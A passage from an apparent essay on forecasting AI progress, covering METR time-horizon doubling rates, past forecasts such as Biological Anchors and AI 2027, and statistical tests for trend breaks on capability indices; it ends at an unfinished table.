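New tasks account for part of the change. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR switched to the revised suite, the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, so the measured gain between the same two models rose from 54-fold to 91-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time much more than changing how researchers analyse a given set of tasks.

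METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the AIs' attempts at them. The interval shows how much the estimate might differ with another set of tasks, but it does not allow for a future change in the pace of progress. A forecast range made by putting 107 and 161 days into the growth formula therefore leaves out future shocks to progress, which accumulate over time.

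### Long and short windows

A long fitting window averages out more noise, while a short one reacts sooner when the pace changes. If the underlying rate is constant, the longest available window is best. Consistent with this, Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, though few of their records were long enough to test longer windows.

The AI record gives less support for a constant rate. METR's trend line rises by 1.9 doublings a year when fitted to data since 2019, and by 2.8 when fitted to data since 2023. But by the random-walk formula, a drift estimated from less than three years of these noisy data has a standard error of about 0.9 doublings a year, as large as the gap between the two rates. The faster rate may therefore reflect a real change or a run of good years. Formal tests can help tell these apart, but they also need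 data from before the change. WeirdML V2, the benchmark where Epoch AI found no acceleration, had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived.

Choosing the window's start date after looking at the chart makes the problem worse. Someone who sees the points steepen in 2024 and fits a line from 2024 onwards has used the data to choose the most favourable start date, and the usual interval does not account for that choice. It is safer to fit a trend to each of several windows, forecast from each, and treat the spread of the forecasts as part of the uncertainty. The forecaster can also keep the whole record but give older models less weight.

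### Calendar time or effective compute

A forecaster can regress the logarithm of time horizon on the logarithm of effective compute instead of on the date. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and better methods add one more doubling. Effective compute then grows by 3.3 doublings a year. If time horizon grows by 2.8 doublings a year, each doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 0.84 doublings of time horizon.

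Forecasts based on calendar time and on effective compute are identical as long as effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. If chip shortages halved the number of physical compute doublings a year while algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow by about 2.2 doublings a year, and the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from 4.3 to 6.6 months. After two years, the forecast from calendar time would be about four times as high as the one from compute.

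Forecasts of technology costs are a close parallel. Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to the date, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two laws. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so replacing the date with cumulative production, a more causal variable, did little to prevent large errors.

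Effective compute is therefore most useful when a forecaster has specific evidence that inputs will depart from their trend, such as cancelled data centres. Past data alone can't show which variable drives the horizon, because both have risen together. The forecaster must also add the error in the compute forecast to the uncertainty about how compute relates to ability.

### Forecasting December 2026

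Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so the forecast for 13 months later is 5 × 2^(13/D) hours, where D is the doubling time in months. The table shows this forecast for three doubling times, and intermediate points on each line.

| Doubling time | February 2026 | Date of reaching 16 hours | December 2026 | December 2026, restarting from 12 hours in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
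| 7 months | 6.4 hours | November 2026 | 18 hours | 34 hours |
| 4 months | 7.7 hours | June 2026 | 48 hours | 74 hours |
| 3.6 months | 8.1 hours | May 2026 | 61 hours | 91 hours |

The first check came in February with Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was above all three lines, but the wide confidence interval included them all. The last column shows the forecasts if the surprise is permanent, as in a random walk. At the old seven-month rate, the forecast nearly doubles, from 18 to 34 hours. Because the measurement is so noisy, a sensible starting point lies between the line and the new estimate.

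On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the leading models had reached the suite's limit by then, six months earlier than they would have on the seven-month line. METR could no longer use the old tasks to distinguish a 48-hour horizon from a 61-hour one. The November update points towards the faster lines, but it uses new tasks, so 61 hours is still not a measured value.

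Cotra published a forecast on January 14. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Starting from five hours, the median implies a doubling time of just under six months, and the 80th percentile implies about 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 4.3 months. Cotra had given only a 20% chance to growth faster than that.

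By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its dataset would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra now guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching that from 12 hours in February requires doubling about every three and a half months.

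The January range was narrow as well as low. A bell curve in doublings that matches its percentiles gives less than a 1% chance of a horizon of 100 hours or more. The regression on the seven models gives about 18%, and the random walk about 21%. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical forecasts because they use METR's revised horizons, which Cotra did not have in January. Even so, a forecast whose median falls between two slopes should have a range wide enough to include both.

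The exponential form has held up better than any particular slope. Newsroom America reports that growth on automatically checkable tasks was still exponential in November. Estimates of the doubling time, however, have ranged from about three to seven months. A forecaster can reasonably extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale if they give its slope as a range rather than a single number.

The form of the trend may be less reliable for longer tasks. Cotra points out that people can rarely split up an hour of debugging, but can divide a month-long project into parts and work on them in parallel. If an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks can do the same, it may be able to work through projects of almost any length. Its horizon, measured as the time one person would need, would then grow superexponentially without a comparable increase in the difficulty of the individual parts. Cotra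 thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

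## How past forecasts of both kinds have fared

Cotra had underestimated AI progress before. Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, was the best-known forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then projected when a company could afford that much.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many AGI would take, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and took a weighted average. One guess started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra also projected spending on AI, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. The resulting median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

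Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the projected growth rates with Epoch AI's later figures.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at Cotra's rates and about 140,000-fold at Epoch AI's. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap comes from algorithmic efficiency.

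Cotra took that rate mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. The compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30%, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow benchmarks they can optimise directly than they would on AGI. The actual gain was about 200% a year. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. The unadjusted trend would also have been too slow, but Cotra's adjustment made the error worse. Cotra had warned that this was the least researched part of the model.

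Cotra's AGI date can't be checked yet, but she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added automation feedback, gave 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

*Biological Anchors* was partly a mixture, since it spread its weight over very different compute requirements, but it used single values for the growth rates, which mattered more. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible requirement barely changes the result. Growth rates have a large effect because the gap to AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 consensus, partly because it left out uncertainty about growth.

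A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. If so, Cotra might have responded to a higher rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting another number until the date looked reasonable again. Readers can't rule this out from the published reasoning, because every parameter left room for judgement.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

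In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The table shows the forecasters' results for June 2022.

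| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Image recognition under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected the top MATH score to reach about 52% in 2025, but models made about that much progress in the first year. The forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate, because few models had been tested on the benchmark and the best score was 6.9%.

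The size of the MATH miss was also partly due to luck. Google announced the record-breaking model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in large steps, a single deadline can make a forecast look much better or worse than it was.

Steinhardt then made a personal forecast for June 2023, combining overall trends with a list of specific improvements researchers might make. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of that forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again put MMLU far too low, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already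 give about 74%.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecast and found that most of the listed improvements to MATH scores had happened, but the list had left out the effect of training larger models on more data. Two good forecasts are a small sample, but the second-year results suggest that people can correct a large underestimate once they have seen it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

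The tournament (XPT) brought together 169 participants in 2022. Some were specialists in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
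|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. It is therefore fairer to treat the table as one large surprise about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1-in-30,000 chance of all four happening.

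Participants did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts on all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

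### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

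| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
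| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of about 10 percentage points. The forecast ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome about 81% of the time, very close to the intended rate. However, only about 150 people gave usable ranges, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing the analysis.

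The timing of the survey helped respondents forecast FrontierMath results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% in OpenAI's own tests. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The respondents' success on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence of their ability to foresee a jump, because the largest one of the period had already happened.

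Survey respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

### Claims that progress was hitting a wall

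The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. In late 2024, the press reported disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. Many commentators predicted a plateau again in August 2025, when GPT-5 seemed to them a smaller advance than its name had led them to expect. The table shows what followed each time.

| Time of the claim | What followed |
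|---|---|
| March 2022 | The record on MATH rose from about 7% to 50% in June 2022, and to 70% within another year. |
| Late 2024 | In December, o3 raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72% and the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. |
| August 2025 | METR's estimated time horizon rose from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. |

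All three failed within months as predictions that AI would soon stop becoming more capable. Even at the time, GPT-5's time horizon was slightly above the trend line fitted to METR's data.

The narrower claim, that larger pretraining runs would matter less for a while, did better and was partly right. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies had turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models think for longer. Those methods produced much of the progress that followed, so the smaller role of larger pretraining runs didn't mean that capabilities would level off.

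OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss show that pretraining also kept improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that there was never a plateau, but would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show whether each extra unit of compute was producing less improvement, as many of the claims in late 2024 held.

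The wall claims are hard to score because few of them came with a measure, a deadline or a probability. Suppose one person had put the chance of a plateau at 20% on each of the three occasions, and another had put it at 80%. If the occasions were independent, the chance of seeing no plateau on any of them would be 51% by the first person's estimate and less than 1% by the second's. The record is therefore strong evidence against the second estimate and almost none against the first.

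Predictions of a sudden leap have failed too. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin wrongly predicted that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin could.

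### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much more detailed regime forecast. It describes progress through 2025, then the automation of AI research and an acceleration to superintelligence during 2027. It includes many dated figures that can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, judged in February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

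The pace multiplier is 1 when progress matches the scenario, 0.5 when it is half as fast and 2 when it is twice as fast. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the actual change by the predicted change. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13, or a pace of about 0.2.

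Another method compares how long the same change took in the scenario and in reality. In the scenario, leading AI companies reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in April, reached it in October, after six months, so the actual pace was about a third of the scenario's. Both examples are simplified calculations from the published figures, and the scores in Lifland and Kokotajlo's spreadsheet may differ.

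The choice of method matters most for quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose a quantity is forecast to double every four months but actually doubles every six. After a year, the forecast is 8 times the starting level and the actual value is 4 times. Dividing the actual gain by the forecast gain (3/7) gives 43% of the forecast pace, while dividing the number of doublings (2/3) gives 67%. The second figure is the better guide to how late the forecast milestones will be.

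The grade also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

#### How averaging changes the grade

Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, where progress was mostly on pace. Across all 15, the mean score was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each category separately and then combined the results, which gave between 58% and 66%. They preferred this method because they were less uncertain about the growth of compute than about what capabilities it would produce.

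As an example with invented scores, suppose the seven compute predictions each score 90%, and four other categories contain two predictions each, all scoring 62%. The average is 75% over the 15 predictions and 68% over the five categories.

One of the lowest scores was for uplift, the degree to which AI speeds up software research. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts attributes a score of 17% mostly to the forecasters changing their minds about the level of uplift, not its growth. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 because of a METR study they saw after publishing the scenario. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift had grown from the revised starting point, but the grade compared it with the original one. The low score therefore reflects an error about the level of uplift in April 2025 as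 well as an error about how it would change.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of new data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. The August grading also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the later figures don't by themselves show that progress caught up.

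#### What the pace implies

A forecaster can convert the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by that pace. The scenario's final acceleration runs from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would come 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo give. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both calculations assume that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and hiring to grow more slowly, and moved their dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

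The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on pace. AI agents, for example, became useful to programmers but struggled to find a wide public. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, however, and the real lead was two months at most. In the August update, the forecasters rated their account of early 2026 as very accurate and that of mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China had not consolidated its AI projects as described. An outsider might have been less generous, since the forecasters were grading their own descriptions.

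The grading so far provides little evidence about the scenario's most distinctive prediction, that feedback from automated research will make growth much faster. The scenario places most of that acceleration in 2027. For 2025 it predicted rapid improvement with only a modest contribution from automated research, and a steep single trend could have produced similar figures. Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace therefore supports fairly fast growth but can't confirm the later acceleration.

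### How fair the comparison is

People remember forecasts that were influential, bold or spectacularly wrong. *Biological Anchors* and *AI 2027* each received detailed reviews, while thousands of ordinary forecasts from the same years received none. These two records can show how a method goes wrong, but not how often. The contest, the tournament and the survey are better for estimating how often methods fail, because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

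Even these sets lose questions over time. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions that Metaculus forecasters had started answering in 2019, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Early grading can include only resolved questions, which may differ from the rest. For instance, a question about when AI will reach some milestone resolves early if progress is fast but stays open if progress is slow.

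The choice of benchmarks also favours extrapolation, as Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take months to saturate some evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years. A benchmark with several years of regular improvement is therefore unusual.

Few regime forecasts are specific enough to score. No published set of plateau, jump and feedback forecasts has probabilities and resolved outcomes for a number of questions comparable to the benchmark set. We therefore can't conclude from the past record that single trends beat well-made mixtures, because hardly anyone has tested such mixtures.

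### Whether extrapolation has beaten intuition

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. It says the compute-based forecasts of Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who in about 2000 predicted AGI for the late 2020s, have held up well. It also credits Hans Moravec, although his first prediction, made in 1988, was for 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions remain unresolved, and they look good mainly because other forecasts have moved towards them.

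The tournament supports the judgement more directly, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple trend. In a smaller example, the survey's largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, which Epoch AI attributes partly to respondents who described the test as hard instead of extending its existing trend. Cotra's judgement-based adjustment of the algorithmic trend also made a forecast worse.

Trend-based forecasts can still miss. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations of benchmark progress. The result was 40.7%. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published figures for the end of 2026 that were meant to continue the trend. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that they were too low.

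Lifland's own forecasts do not yet show whether intuition is more accurate than a model. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, an AI better at programming than the best engineers. Lifland distrusted the model's simplifications and chose 2030. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth, but the superhuman coder had not arrived, so Lifland was judging one forecast by a newer one. By the autumn, Lifland and colleagues were forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive in 2027, which makes December 2028 look better than 2030.

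Extrapolation and intuition also overlap, because someone has to choose the measure, the starting date and the slope. These choices account for several of the errors above. Steinhardt's successful second forecast combined trends with a list of possible improvements. The evidence supports starting from a trend where a reasonably long one exists and moving away from it only for a specific reason, but it doesn't support trusting any curve a forecaster fits.

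### One year ahead and several years ahead

Recent forecasts looking about a year ahead have been fairly good. The 2025 survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were often close, and the ranges were about the right width. Metaculus and Steinhardt also did well in 2023. The main warning is the 2022 result on MATH, which showed that one new model can bring several years of expected progress at once. Forecasts of revenue and public opinion were worse than forecasts of test scores, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't imply accurate forecasts of AI's effects on the world.

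A more recent panel also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

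The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first published in 2025. Doubling every four months, close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023, would have given a horizon of about 6.3 hours. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Combined with their 2026 forecast, this implies a doubling only about every three years from then on. Such a slowdown is possible, but it would be a change in the trend, and forecasters who expect one should explain why.

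In forecasts two or three years ahead, tournament participants clearly tended to underestimate AI progress, superforecasters more so than AI experts. Todd finds the same order for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would take six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

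Errors in a growth rate compound over time. Cotra's rate for effective compute implies a shortfall of a factor of 3 after one year, which a forecaster could easily have mistaken for noise, but a factor of about 230 after five years. Forecasters therefore need to check the growth rates behind long-range forecasts regularly, well before the final dates.

There are still too few results beyond five years to rank the methods. *Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. After two years, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were open or too early to grade. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on risks by 2100, so a good short-term record doesn't identify the best long-term forecasters. The next group of tournament questions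 resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

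## Testing whether a trend has broken

A trend line that bends once has the equation:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − c)

Here c is the breakpoint and d is the change in slope after it. If d is zero, the equation becomes the single line y = a + bt, so the best two-piece fit can never have a larger sum of squared residuals (SSR) than the best single line. The SSR adds up the squared distances between the line and the points. It is nearly always smaller for two pieces, because the bend can follow random scatter. A forecaster has to judge whether the reduction in SSR is bigger than scatter alone would produce.

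### A penalty for extra parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each parameter:

BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted parameters. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A single line has two parameters, a and b. A two-piece line has four, because d and c are also estimated from the data. With 12 points, the two extra parameters add about 5 to the BIC, so the bend has to reduce the SSR by about a third for the two-piece line to have the lower BIC.

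The 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record when they came out are a good test case. Their scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
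| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 |

Suppose a forecaster had tested for a bend in the trend after each of the last three releases, requiring at least three models on each side of the bend.

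| Latest model included | SSR, one line | SSR, two pieces | BIC, one line | BIC, two pieces | Best breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (11 models) | 10.3 | 9.2 | **4.1** | 7.6 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (12 models) | 14.3 | 9.1 | 7.1 | **6.6** | February 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 (13 models) | 14.7 | 10.5 | **6.7** | 7.4 | October 2025 |

For the 12 models up to April, the single line has a BIC of 12 × ln(14.3/12) + 2 × ln 12 = 2.1 + 5.0 = 7.1. The two-piece line has a BIC of 12 × ln(9.1/12) + 4 × ln 12 = −3.3 + 9.9 = 6.6.

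In March the test clearly favored a single line over one with a bend. In April, after GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the single line, the test favored a two-piece line, with progress doubling from 13 to 26 points a year. Seven weeks later Claude Fable 5 scored 2.6 points below the steeper piece, and the test favored the single line again. The April choice made a large difference to the forecast for the end of 2026, which was 170 points with the single line and 180 with the two-piece line.

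The size of the BIC gap shows that neither reversal provided much evidence. Raising e to half the gap gives a rough Bayes factor, the number by which the data should multiply the odds of one model over the other. March's gap of 3.5 favoured the single line by about 6 to 1, while April's gap of 0.5 favoured the bend by 1.3 to 1. The choice of model also depends on counting every parameter. A forecaster who forgot to include the breakpoint as a parameter would have preferred the bend in both April and June.

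### When nobody knows the date in advance

The Chow test compares one line with two when the forecaster has named the breakpoint beforehand. Its statistic is:

F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂)/q] / [SSR₂/(n − p)]

SSR₁ is from the single line and SSR₂ is from the two-piece line. Here q is the number of coefficients allowed to change, and p is the number of coefficients in the two-piece fit, not counting the break date. For a bend, q is 1 and p is 3. The 12 models up to April give an F of 5.2, just above the usual 5% threshold of 5.1. If someone had predicted a break in February 2026 before seeing any scores, this result would be evidence for that break.

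But the February date came from trying every permitted date and keeping the best, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a large F. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest value openly:

sup F = max F(c), over all permitted dates c

The forecaster then compares this with the largest value that a series without a break would typically produce. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) credits Donald Andrews with the general theory, published in 1993. In long series without a trend, with one changing coefficient and 15% of the data excluded at each end, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 when the break date is known to about 8.7 when it is unknown. The right threshold for 12 points along a trend is different, but it must be higher than the Chow test's 5.1, which April's result barely passed.

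Simulation can supply that threshold. In a bootstrap, the forecaster creates thousands of artificial series from the single line and reshuffled residuals, runs the whole search on each, and counts how often the largest F exceeds the largest F from the real data. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends doing this even when published thresholds exist. Published thresholds can also be wrong. Andrews (2003) corrected those in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, which were too low for eight changing coefficients. With 15% trimming, they produced false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

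Trimming is awkward for AI forecasters, who care most about the latest models. With 13 points, excluding 15% at each end prevents the test from placing a break among roughly the last two releases. Relaxing the rule would let one or two scores define a new regime, as GPT-5.5 Pro almost did.

Casini and Perron warn that standard tests can report breaks too often when errors persist from one model to the next. A test for a single break can also miss a real change. One of the hardest patterns to detect is a pair of breaks with the same regime before the first and after the second, such as a year of fast progress followed by a return to the old rate. Casini and Perron therefore suggest testing first for any number of breaks up to a limit, rather than for exactly one.

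### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the two-piece method to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The two-piece fit had a lower BIC than a single line (47.0 versus 50.4), which Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7. It also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resamples of the data.

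The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The date interval ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, but this doesn't rule them out as the cause. The fitted line is continuous, so if scores jumped in September, the best fit would steepen earlier and cut through the jump.

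The later data do contain a jump. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line was at 137.3 points for reasoning models and 132.6 for other models. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate. A forecaster who fits only a continuous bend will therefore mistake part of the jump for a change in slope, and will carry the error into every later year of the forecast.

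Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. They used an earlier version of the ECI, so the agreement adds little independent support. More usefully, they tested the detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. When the simulated pace never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

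Ho and colleagues' detector raised an alarm whenever the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first, with no penalty for the extra parameters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the detector never misses a real acceleration. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance only to 40%. They therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

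### Testing curves on later data

BIC and sup F are calculated from the same data used to fit a curve. In April 2026 Epoch AI instead compared curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. It fitted eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The mathematics index uses the same kind of statistical model as the ECI to combine individual questions from several benchmarks, including MATH and FrontierMath.

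| Curve | Formula | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
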